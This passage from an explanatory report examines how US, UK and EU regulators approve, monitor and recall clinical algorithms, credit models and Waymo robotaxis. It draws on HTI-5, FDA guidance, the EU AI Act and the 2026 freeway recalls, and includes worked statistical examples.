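In December 2025, the office proposed a rule called HTI-5 that would drop both requirements. It wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute. It also had no public evidence that the information had led hospitals to remove untested algorithms or test tools on their own patients. When it adopted HTI-1, the office had estimated that better-informed choices of sepsis models alone could save up to $3 billion over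 ten years. It now concluded that the expected benefits were not appearing.

This is weak evidence that nobody used the information. The first systems with source attributes had been running for less than a year, and the office did not cite a survey or usage records. It relied partly on a letter that software developers, who wanted fewer requirements, sent in April 2025, a few months after the rule took effect. Their claim that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to study such information is plausible. But the people most likely to need it are those who choose a hospital's software, and they may read it only once per tool. A label can also improve a product even if few customers read it, because the developer has to test the product to report the results.

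The developers had a stronger argument about competition. HTI-1 applied to developers of certified software but not to other companies selling similar tools, and the office acknowledged that it lacked the authority to cover everyone. This gap could justify asking Congress for broader rules as easily as removing the existing ones. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the information to a nutrition label in a letter opposing the change.

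The office finalized HTI-5 on October 26, 2026. It removed 14 certification criteria, far fewer than the 34 it had proposed, and *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the rule as significantly scaled back. But *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule still eliminates the required information on AI models. Most of the changes take effect on December 27, 60 days after publication, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026). Hospitals must still make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex or other protected traits, so they will have to get that information from suppliers another way.

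### Accurate reasons for the wrong goal

An explanation can describe exactly how a model scored someone without showing whether the model's objective was right. For example, the care-management tool might have ranked a patient with five chronic conditions low because their medical costs were low the year before. That explanation would have been true, and the patient could have checked every bill without finding a mistake. Obermeyer's team needed the records of thousands of patients to show that cost was a bad proxy for health needs.

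Fair-lending problems can escape notice in the same way. Congress required reasons for refusals partly to discourage discrimination, and the requirement makes it harder for a lender to refuse people openly because of race. But in the imaginary city described earlier, all 1,000 people refused in the south would receive the same accurate reason, their address, and none could tell from it that 800 of them belonged to one group.

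Sometimes a reason makes people question the goal. A doctor who reads that a very ill patient scored low because of low spending may well ask why the tool is predicting costs. Someone who fell behind on payments during a hospital stay may ask why illness counts the same as carelessness. But neither the US notice nor the EU explanation has to justify the choice of what the model predicts. The borrower can dispute a wrong date or a debt that belongs to someone else, but only the developer, the lender or lawmakers can change the definition of a bad loan.

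Information about the whole tool is more useful for finding a wrong objective. If a supplier claims that its product identifies the patients with the greatest medical need, but the product description lists next year's spending as the predicted outcome, a hospital can see the mismatch before scoring anyone. HTI-1 might not have covered the care-management tool, because the rule applied only to tools supplied with certified records software. Hospitals can still ask any supplier what its product predicts and how well it works for patients like theirs, but once HTI-5 takes effect, a developer won't have to publish the answers to keep its certification.

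## Approval before use

A regulator could check what a product predicts once for all hospitals, instead of leaving each hospital to ask the supplier. Whether anyone checks this before a system is used depends on the sector and the country.

| System | What somebody must show first | Who decides it is ready | Who examines the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| US clinical software outside device law | That it meets four legal criteria | The developer | No regulator |
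| US clinical software that counts as a device | Safety and effectiveness, or equivalence to an existing product | The regulator | The regulator, through the product's stated use |
| Driverless car, US federal law | That its equipment meets federal standards | The manufacturer | Nobody outside the company |
| Driverless car, UK law of 2024 | That it can drive safely and legally | The government | The government, through general principles |
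| Credit model at a large US bank | That it works as the bank intends | The bank | The bank |
| Credit score in the EU, from December 2027 | Risk controls, suitable data, accuracy, human oversight | The developer | The developer, who must document it |

### Clinical software that escapes device law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States, doesn't review all the software that advises doctors. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took software out of the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets them:

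1. The software does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern of repeated sensor readings.
2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to health professionals, without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets them review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

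For example, software that uses a single blood-glucose result can meet the first criterion, but software that reads a continuous glucose monitor can't. Software that advises patients doesn't meet the third criterion.

For the fourth, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended patients, the inputs, the method, the data and the validation results in plain language, and that the software flag missing information. In one of the agency's examples, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, remains a device because the developer has not adequately disclosed the inputs, whether the validation data were independent, or which variables mattered most. Developers who want to avoid device regulation therefore still have a reason to publish some of the information that HTI-5 no longer requires.

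The four criteria concern a tool's inputs, users and transparency. A tool that predicted a poor proxy could meet them all if its developer disclosed the proxy clearly, and the FDA would not have to consider whether the proxy was the right thing to predict.

### The January 2026 guidance

The FDA published new guidance on January 6, 2026 and a slightly corrected version on January 29. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The agency still thinks such software fails the third criterion, which it reads as requiring a list of options. But it no longer intends to enforce device requirements if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software otherwise meets the criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not defined how a developer should judge whether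 only one option is appropriate.

The agency's examples help somewhat. Without FDA oversight, a tool may estimate a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but may not predict a cardiovascular event within 24 hours. It may also recommend a single course of care for chronic back pain, but not for back pain after an accident, when a patient may need immediate treatment.

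The FDA also removed automation bias and time pressure from its discussion of the third criterion. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* concludes that this widens the range of software that can escape device rules. The effect is probably small for urgent tools, because software must meet all four criteria to escape those rules, and the FDA still considers both factors under the fourth. The agency reasons that a doctor facing an emergency is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

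Time alone doesn't make a review effective, though. In the experiment described earlier, biased pneumonia predictions misled clinicians who were judging written cases, with no patient waiting. The FDA's fourth criterion depends on what a doctor could check, but the agency says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can do the checking.

Sepsis alarms remain devices under the guidance because they give a specific diagnostic output and support urgent decisions. The Epic Sepsis Model fits that description. But the guidance is not binding, and hospitals had been using Epic's model for years before this version of the guidance appeared.

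### How the FDA reviews a device

A developer whose software counts as a device usually has three routes to the market. The 510(k) route requires the developer to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. De Novo review is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for high-risk devices. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, reports that most AI devices have come through the 510(k) route and that radiology has more of them than any other specialty.

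All three routes require a statement of intended use, which lets reviewers question the objective. If a company claims that its product detects sepsis, reviewers can ask what counted as sepsis in the tests. The 510(k) route is weaker in this respect because reviewers compare the product with an earlier one. If the earlier product used a poor proxy, an equivalent product may use it too.

Reviewers also look at how the developer tested the software. In its 2024 guidance on changes to AI devices, transcribed in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), the FDA wrote that test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from several sites. This guards against a model that works only where its developers built it. A few test sites may still not be enough, since Epic's revised model needed different cut-offs at four health systems.

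### Agreeing to changes in advance

Developers often want to retrain a model after approval, and a significant change normally needs a new application. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to approve a **predetermined change control plan** along with the device. The developer can then make the planned changes without applying again.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the three parts of such a plan. The first lists the specific changes planned and whether they will apply everywhere or only at certain sites. The second explains how the developer will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, and what results the model must achieve. The third assesses the risks and benefits of each change and of all of them together. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

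The agency's example is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers during a procedure. Its plan allows the manufacturer to make detection faster as long as sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds) and specificity (the share of harmless tissue it correctly leaves unhighlighted) stay above set levels. The manufacturer can release a retrained version that works 20% faster with equivalent accuracy without a new application, but it must apply again to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug.

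Suppose a plan requires a screening tool to catch at least 90% of cases and clear at least 85% of healthy patients. Minimum levels like these can leave room for a change in values.

| Version | Cases caught | Healthy patients cleared | Missed cases per 10,000 patients | False alarms per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 85% | 10 | 1,470 |
| Retrained | 90% | 90% | 20 | 980 |

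The figures assume that 200 of the 10,000 patients have the disease. Both versions meet the minimum levels, but the retrained one misses ten more cases and raises 490 fewer false alarms. That is an improvement only if a missed case is less than 49 times as bad as a false alarm. The FDA expects changes to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, so a reviewer might object. The plan could prevent this by also specifying how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case and requiring that net benefit not fall.

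A competitor that uses the device as the comparison in its own 510(k) submission must use the version the FDA originally authorised, so that changes made under a plan don't become the standard for other companies' products.

### Cars that their makers certify

US carmakers certify their own vehicles under a system Congress set up in 1966. NHTSA writes safety standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, the manufacturer declares that its cars comply, and the agency can test them later. No federal standard yet covers how an automated driving system behaves in traffic. If a driverless car has ordinary controls and compliant equipment, its maker needs no federal approval for the software or its updates. Waymo could therefore send its August 2025 software release to its fleet without asking a federal official to examine how the cars would behave around school buses.

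NHTSA has considered going further for years. Its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) outlined voluntary and mandatory options, including new standards. In January 2025, it proposed a programme called AV STEP in *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025). Participants would report regularly to the agency and supply an independent assessment of their safety arguments, according to PolicyRisk's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*. In return, they could use a special route to exemptions from standards that don't suit driverless cars. Because joining would be voluntary, a company with weak safety arguments could stay out.

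The agency's rulemaking plans for 2026 include "ADS Performance Assessment" (RIN 2127-AM99), which concerns tests of driving behaviour. Federal law requires safety standards to be objective, so a test needs clear conditions and a clear pass mark. These are easier to set for braking when a dummy steps into the road than for a conflict between traffic rules. A tester could still stage such a conflict, for example by putting a vehicle with a siren behind a car that is waiting for a school bus, and fail any car that moves past the bus.

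States control which companies may operate driverless cars on their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company also needs permission from the state's utilities commission to carry paying passengers. The state can stop a company at each stage, or withdraw permission as it did from Cruise. But it relies heavily on evidence and assurances from the applicant, and many other states require less.

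### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government authorisation before a vehicle can legally drive itself. The company behind the vehicle takes responsibility for how it drives. The government must publish safety principles that aim for cars to drive at least as safely as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads to be safer overall. In 2025, the government said it planned to have the whole system in place in the second half of 2027.

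This standard is stricter than matching the average driver. Suppose careless or drunk drivers account for 10% of miles and crash six times as often per mile as everyone else. The average crash rate is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 times the careful drivers' rate, so a car that only matches the average crashes 50% more often per mile than a careful driver. The standard is also stricter about following traffic rules. On the morning in Austin when five human drivers passed a stopped school bus, passing it was normal on that street, but a careful and competent driver would have waited.

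The Act does not make traffic law an absolute constraint. A vehicle counts as driving legally if its risk of committing an offence is acceptably low, so somebody must still decide how many illegal passes of a school bus are acceptable. (Zero would be hard to guarantee, since a camera can always miss a stop arm.)

Countries that use United Nations vehicle regulations, including Britain and EU members, generally have an authority approve a type of vehicle before sale. The UN's 2020 regulation on automated lane keeping comes with a model of a competent driver, who takes 0.75 seconds to respond and then brakes at up to 0.774 g. At 60 km/h, that driver travels 12.5 metres before braking and about 18 more before stopping. If an obstacle appears less than about 31 metres ahead, the model driver would hit it too, so the automated car's crash counts as unavoidable. The model helps to judge sudden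 braking but not to rank one traffic rule against another. The UN's newer regulation on automated driving systems therefore combines tests with audits of the manufacturer, reports from the road and a safety case.

### Safety cases

A **safety case** is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable in a particular setting. It breaks that claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The technical standard UL 4600 describes how to build and assess one for an autonomous vehicle.

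For school buses, the main claim might be that the car will not pass a stopped bus while its signals are on. Three further claims would have to support it:

- The car recognises the signals reliably in daylight, darkness and rain.
- Once it has stopped for them, no other goal can make it move.
- Every software update leaves the first two claims true.

Test results could support the first claim. The second is about the priority ordering, and an engineer trying to prove it at Waymo in 2025 would have had to examine the feature that kept cars out of the way of buses. The third would have needed a new check when Waymo changed its predictions that August. A safety case is better suited than a driving test to finding a wrong objective because the company has to write down what it wants the car to do and why that is safe.

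A safety case can also become paperwork that defends a decision already made. In 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. Independent assessors help only if they look for reasons the argument might be wrong and can delay the launch.

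### Why banks check credit models

No US regulator approves a bank's credit model before use. The bank validates it, and supervisors may examine how well the bank manages its models. The Federal Reserve and the other two federal bank supervisors jointly issued the current guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 version on April 17, 2026.

Reviewers validate a model by first examining its design, assumptions and data, then comparing its predictions with what happened and continuing to monitor it as conditions change. The supervisors recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and influential enough to get a model changed. Validation generally comes before first use, though a bank with an urgent business need can use a model earlier if it adds controls, such as limits on that use.

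Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative AI and AI agents from it because these are new and changing quickly. The OCC, one of the supervisors, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it plans to request information on banks' use of AI, and withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

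The supervisors define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" and suggest judging a model's importance partly by its effect on the business, for example by the size of the loan portfolio. By that measure, a bank may consider a model for small emergency loans unimportant, even if a wrong refusal is disastrous for the applicant.

Comparing predictions with outcomes also finds some errors more easily than others. Take a lender with the $300 profit, $4,700 loss and 6% cut-off used earlier, and two groups whose risk the model gets wrong:

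| | Predicted default risk | True default risk | Decision | Average cost of the error to the lender | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 4% | 8% | Accept | $100 per applicant | Twice the expected defaults |
| Second group | 8% | 4% | Refuse | $100 per applicant in lost profit | Nothing |

The two errors cost the lender the same, but validators will notice only the first unless the lender gives loans to some refused applicants or finds out how those applicants repaid other debts. Validation therefore protects the bank from bad loans much better than it protects good borrowers from refusal. Supervisors have a sound reason to concentrate on losses, since a failing bank harms its depositors and the wider economy. Fair-lending law is supposed to protect applicants but covers only some of the ways a model can harm them.

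### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use in Annex III. It also classes medical software as high-risk if the software is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that device law already requires an outside body to assess. The Act's requirements mostly do not apply directly to vehicles, but the EU must take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

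Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout each system's life. They must use suitable data, keep technical records, design the system to log events, tell users about its limits, make human oversight possible as Article 14 requires, and achieve appropriate accuracy and security. Organisations that use credit scoring must assess its effects on fundamental rights before they first use it.

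Two less prominent duties directly concern the objective. Developers have to record what the system is designed to optimise for and which trade-offs they made. They also have to state what they assume the data measure. Under the second duty, the developer of a medical tool like the one that predicted spending would have to state that it treats spending as a measure of need. A lender's supplier would have to state that it treats missed payments as a measure of creditworthiness.

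An assumption may go unchallenged even when it is written down. Developers of credit-scoring systems assess their own systems and declare them compliant, while an outside body assesses most medical AI. Authorities can later demand a credit-scoring system's records, but they don't approve in advance which outcome the system predicts.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, a week before most of the duties for credit scoring were due to start, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* gives the original deadlines, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* the new ones:

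| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring and other uses in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Medical devices and other regulated products in Annex I | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Systems on the market by their deadline are generally exempt from these duties until their design changes significantly, so an established credit-scoring system could remain exempt for years. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments also give developers a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. That could make it easier to test credit models for unequal effects.

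### Colorado's retreat

Colorado came closest to a similar law in the United States. Its 2024 AI Act would have required organisations to run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of high-risk systems, including those used in lending and health care. On May 14, 2026, before those duties took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 to replace the act. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the new law drops both requirements.

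Colorado's replacement law focuses on notices, documentation and consumers' rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares this approach to the federal credit-reporting law of 1970. People will learn more about decisions already made about them, but no organisation will have to examine its system's likely effects beforehand. Individual notices are a poor way to discover that a system has the wrong objective, as explained in the previous section.

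The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but enforcement may start later. The AI company xAI sued over the original act, and a court has paused enforcement of both versions. According to LawFuel, the pause lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI will file only after the state finishes writing the detailed rules.

### Is approval worth the delay?

Advance approval has a drawback that is easy to overlook, because nobody can identify the patients who would have benefited from a product still under review. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a letter to the FDA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warned that poorly designed rules could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. Its members would profit from faster approval, but the Swedish breast-screening trial suggests that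 such delays can harm patients.

A simple comparison shows when review is worthwhile. Let q be the chance that a new tool is harmful, s the share of harmful tools that the review catches, h the harm such a tool does each month, and T the number of months it would stay in use before somebody withdrew it. Let g be the monthly benefit of a good tool and m the length of the review in months. Ignoring good tools that reviewers wrongly reject, review does more good than harm if

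q × s × h × T > (1 − q) × g × m.

Suppose a good tool saves two lives a month and a harmful one causes two deaths a month. One tool in five is harmful, and a six-month review catches half of those. If hospitals would otherwise withdraw a harmful tool after two years, the review prevents an average of 4.8 deaths per tool reviewed and causes 9.6 by delaying good tools. If the harm would otherwise go unnoticed for five years, the review prevents 12 deaths per tool, which is more than the delay causes.

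Advance review is therefore most valuable where harm is hard to see afterwards. When a robotaxi passes a school bus, the bus's camera may record it. Wrongly refused borrowers and poor proxies are much harder to spot. On this reasoning, credit models deserve more outside scrutiny before use than they get. (Driverless cars may still deserve it because a single failure can kill.)

The length of a review matters as much as its quality. Testing whether a sepsis alarm saves lives takes months or years, but a reviewer could find out in an afternoon that a tool sold to identify medical need predicts spending instead. Checking a tool's objective first would catch some of the worst faults with little delay.

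The FDA is also testing earlier access to products through its TEMPO pilot, which covers digital devices for managing patients' health. FDA (2026) announced the first participant in July. 康 (2026), in *美國FDA推試點計畫 加速生成式AI醫療設備上市*, reports that the pilot now lets some generative AI devices reach patients before authorisation, including products from Cadence and Limbic, so that the agency can learn from real use. This reduces the harm caused by delay but exposes the first patients to more risk, so it makes sense only if somebody measures the results closely enough to stop a bad product quickly.

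Tools that hospitals build themselves raise a similar problem, since a full device review might stop a hospital from making small improvements. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create a separate system for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He would regulate these models, but not as commercial devices.

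### What tests miss

Rare failures limit what any approval can establish. If a system fails at a rate r, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is about e^(−rn). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a tester needs

n = ln(20)/r, or about 3/r.

American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a driverless fleet would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Strictly, the count would start again after any software update that changed how the cars drive.

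Staged tests are far more efficient. If a car wrongly passes one stopped school bus in 1,000, a tester who arranges 3,000 encounters in simulation or on a track will probably see the error at least once. But the encounters have to include whatever triggers the fault. Waymo's school-bus fault might never have appeared in 3,000 repetitions on an otherwise empty road.

Medical tests have the same weakness. A trial with 1,000 patients will probably miss a harm that affects one in 10,000, and a tool that works well on average can fail in a group the trial hardly included. Examining the specification helps because a reviewer can ask in advance what the system should do when two rules conflict or an input is missing. Somebody still has to watch the system in use to catch the failures that neither the reviewers nor the designers think of.

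## Monitoring, recalls and withdrawal after deployment

Correcting a fault in a system already in use takes six steps: detecting the problem, restricting the system to prevent further harm, finding the cause, fixing it, verifying the fix, and resuming normal use. Restricting a system before anyone understands the fault interrupts some useful service, but waiting for an explanation leaves people exposed to the fault. In the car industry, the main public record of these steps is the recall, a manufacturer's formal notice to a regulator of a safety defect and its remedy. A recalled robotaxi rarely has to go to a garage, because the company can send new software to the whole fleet.

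### Thirteen cars in construction zones

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a sign marking a freeway ramp as closed and into a construction zone. Five more cars did the same on April 19. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that an internal committee began reviewing the events on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them.

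On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones separating their lane from a closed one and into lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until engineers found the root causes. On June 8, Waymo's safety board decided to recall all 3,871 cars that could use freeways without a driver.

Waymo wrote that the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. It left the form's separate entry for the cause blank. A car that swerves between cones to avoid a drifting truck may have recognised the closure but given it too little priority. If the car doesn't recognise that the cones mark a closure, it can't weigh the closure against other hazards. One passenger told The Washington Times (2026) that the trouble began near a merge, which fits either explanation.

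The new software improved recognition, gave construction zones a higher priority, and slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down is a sensible precaution because the car can do it without being certain. Waymo began installing the update on June 16, started returning cars to freeways on June 25, and finished the installation on June 29.

The recall report describes no test of the fix. Waymo may well have tested it, but a manufacturer doesn't have to include the results. After a recall, the regulator tracks what share of vehicles have received the fix, and for a software update that share soon reaches 100% whether or not the fix works.

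### California's order

According to Rivers, Waymo's next recall documents list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Those last three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to overtake a traffic break on Interstate 280, briefly using the shoulder. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, usually so crews can clear the road ahead.

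On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents came after the spring's corrective actions, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo paused driverless freeway trips in the rest of the country the following week. On November 19, it filed two recalls, each covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars.

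| Step | After the May incidents | After the autumn incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Committee met the next day | Eight incidents in five weeks, then three in one day |
| Restrict | Waymo, within a day | California first, then Waymo nationwide |
| Find the cause | Wrong priority, failed recognition or both | Not announced |
| Fix | Software update from June 16 | Still in development in late November |
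| Verify | No test described in the recall report | Waymo must satisfy California |
| Resume | From June 25 | No date |

The cycle failed most clearly at verification. It also failed at restriction in the autumn, when Waymo did not stop its freeway service after eight incidents, although it had done so after seven in May. The May incidents all happened on one day, which makes a pattern easy to notice, while the autumn ones happened about every four and a half days.

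At that rate, a fix like this is also hard to verify on the road. By the rule in the previous section, the whole fleet would need about two weeks of normal freeway driving to have a 95% chance of at least one incident. A cautious trial with one car in a hundred would need nearly four years. Waymo could instead set up closures on a track or in simulation, using many arrangements of signs, cones and trucks. It could then return to freeways in stages, having decided beforehand how many incidents would end the trial.

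California requires Waymo to provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road before they resume driverless trips on freeways, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

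### Losing sight of a police officer

The other November recall concerned junctions where a person directs traffic. It came after a collision in which something temporarily blocked a Waymo car's view of the police officer whose directions it had been following, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating the fleet on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

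A human driver told to stop will stay stopped when a passing lorry hides the officer. Waymo hasn't published enough detail to show why its car didn't, but the software may have treated the order as expired once the car could no longer detect the officer. If so, the remedy would be a rule that an order to stop remains in force until somebody replaces it. This rule would sometimes leave a car waiting after the officer had left, but that is much less harmful than driving into cross traffic, and remote assistance could end the wait.

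Other conflicts are harder to settle in advance. Hogan asks what the car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't an officer, or if an officer directs it onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use. While Waymo's freeway pause lasts, obeying that officer would break the restriction meant to protect construction workers.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo defends its cars mainly by their overall record. By the company's analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June. The calculation is

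reduction = 1 − (Waymo's injury crashes per mile ÷ human drivers' injury crashes per mile).

Waymo's crash rate is fairly easy to calculate because the company knows its mileage and has to report its crashes to the government. The human rate is harder to estimate. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, explain their method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025). They started with police-reported crashes in the areas where Waymo operates and kept those involving passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. They gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs. They also raised the human rate to allow for unreported injury crashes, about 32% of all injury crashes by a federal estimate.

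Correcting for injury crashes that police don't record increases Waymo's advantage but doesn't create it. As a hypothetical example, suppose police record 3 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and Waymo has 0.8, which is 73% fewer. If police miss 32% of injury crashes, the true human rate is 3/0.68, or about 4.4, and Waymo has 82% fewer.

The comparison counts crashes regardless of blame. In June 2026, a speeding SUV hit a Waymo that was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries (The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*). That counts as an injury crash for Waymo, but the human figures include similar crashes, so counting them doesn't favour either side. Insurance claims, which depend more on who was at fault, show a similar result. In a 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re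 and Waymo, Di Lillo and colleagues found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

Waymo's cars would probably also crash less often than careful drivers, which is a stricter comparison. In the earlier example, average drivers crashed 1.5 times as often per mile as careful ones. If that were the true ratio, 82% fewer crashes than average drivers would mean 73% fewer than careful drivers.

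The comparison has other limits. Kusano and colleagues left out freeways, so their results don't show how safe the cars are there. Deaths are too rare for a precise estimate. At the human rate of about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would have only two or three in 270 million. The total also combines many software versions. Suppose a new release drives 10 million miles. At the invented rate of 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, it would be involved in about eight, and a release twice as dangerous in about 16, so the company would probably notice the difference. But if serious injuries were 50 times rarer, the company would expect no more than one from either release.

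### Does a good average excuse repeated breaches?

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, wrote *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* months before the freeway incidents. He asks what should make a company stop operating when it has proof that its software is breaking the law, and suggests giving people outside the company a say in that decision. He counts two failed fixes for the school-bus problem, which leave outsiders little reason to believe the next announcement. He adds that if the violations were new in autumn 2025, the earlier safe miles were driven by different software and didn't predict how the new version would behave.

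Waymo replies that its technology outperforms comparable human drivers and that the freeway incidents flagged by California caused no collisions or injuries. A reader of Koopman's article raised the broader question of whether to accept cars that do worse in a few rare situations if they cause many fewer deaths and injuries overall. On the invented figures, every million miles shifted from Waymo to human drivers would add about 3.6 injury crashes, so shutting down the whole service over the freeway closures would probably hurt more people than it protected.

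California closed the freeways to driverless Waymos but left them on city streets, where the evidence for their safety is strongest. Regulators can use the average safety record to help decide whether the cars should operate at all, but repeated breaches of one rule are better evidence about whether to allow them in places where that rule matters. The average can also improve while some people become less safe, and a construction worker behind a row of cones gains very little from fewer collisions at city junctions.

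The lack of injuries is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If each entry into a closed lane had a 24% chance of injuring somebody, 11 entries would pass without an injury about one time in 20. The real risk is probably far lower, but 11 entries are too few to establish that.

The difference in mileage weakens Koopman's comparison with human drivers. He says a person who illegally passed dozens of school buses would probably have lost their licence, and proposes something like a points system for driverless cars. But at 13,000 miles a year, a person would need more than 20,000 years to drive 270 million miles, and even excellent drivers would commit many offences in that time. A fair system would have to count offences per mile, or better, per encounter with a school bus. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record with school buses could be ten times worse than people's, while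 Waymo says it is better. Outsiders can't settle the question without the number of encounters.

Koopman's argument is stronger when the same offence recurs after a fix. One motorist's violation is little evidence of how the next motorist will drive, but every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so repeated violations show that the fault is still there, however good the fleet's average is. Koopman also proposes federal road tests for stopping at school buses, red lights, pedestrian crossings and railway crossings. A system that failed one would be kept off the road, and if a car later broke the same rule in traffic, the regulator would have clearer grounds for a recall.

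### What companies have to report

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes of cars that use automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. The agency relaxed the order on June 16, 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They now have to report a driverless car's minor crash only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. They no longer have to report a crash solely because a car with driver assistance needs towing.

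The longer deadline makes little difference to yearly statistics, but it could matter when a fault recurs. For example, five Waymos entered construction zones in Phoenix on a single day. The reports are also hard for outsiders to check. The published account of the Scottsdale crash omits the exact day and the street names, and Cruise's omissions after its 2023 crash show how much reporting depends on a company's candour.

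The order's larger gap is that it covers only crashes. None of the autumn incidents in closed lanes involved a crash, so Waymo did not have to report them under the order. Nor did it have to report a car passing a school bus without hitting anybody. Companies must report a safety defect once they decide one exists, but that decision comes late in the cycle. California partly closed this gap on July 1, 2026, when a law passed two years earlier began letting police issue a notice of noncompliance to a company whose driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must pass the notice on to the state.

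Monitoring still depends on someone seeing the violation. Koopman notes that most of the school-bus reports came from Austin because the buses there carry enforcement cameras, while Atlanta relied on people who happened to be watching. A city with no cameras and few complaints may therefore not be any safer.

### A sepsis alert that never sounds

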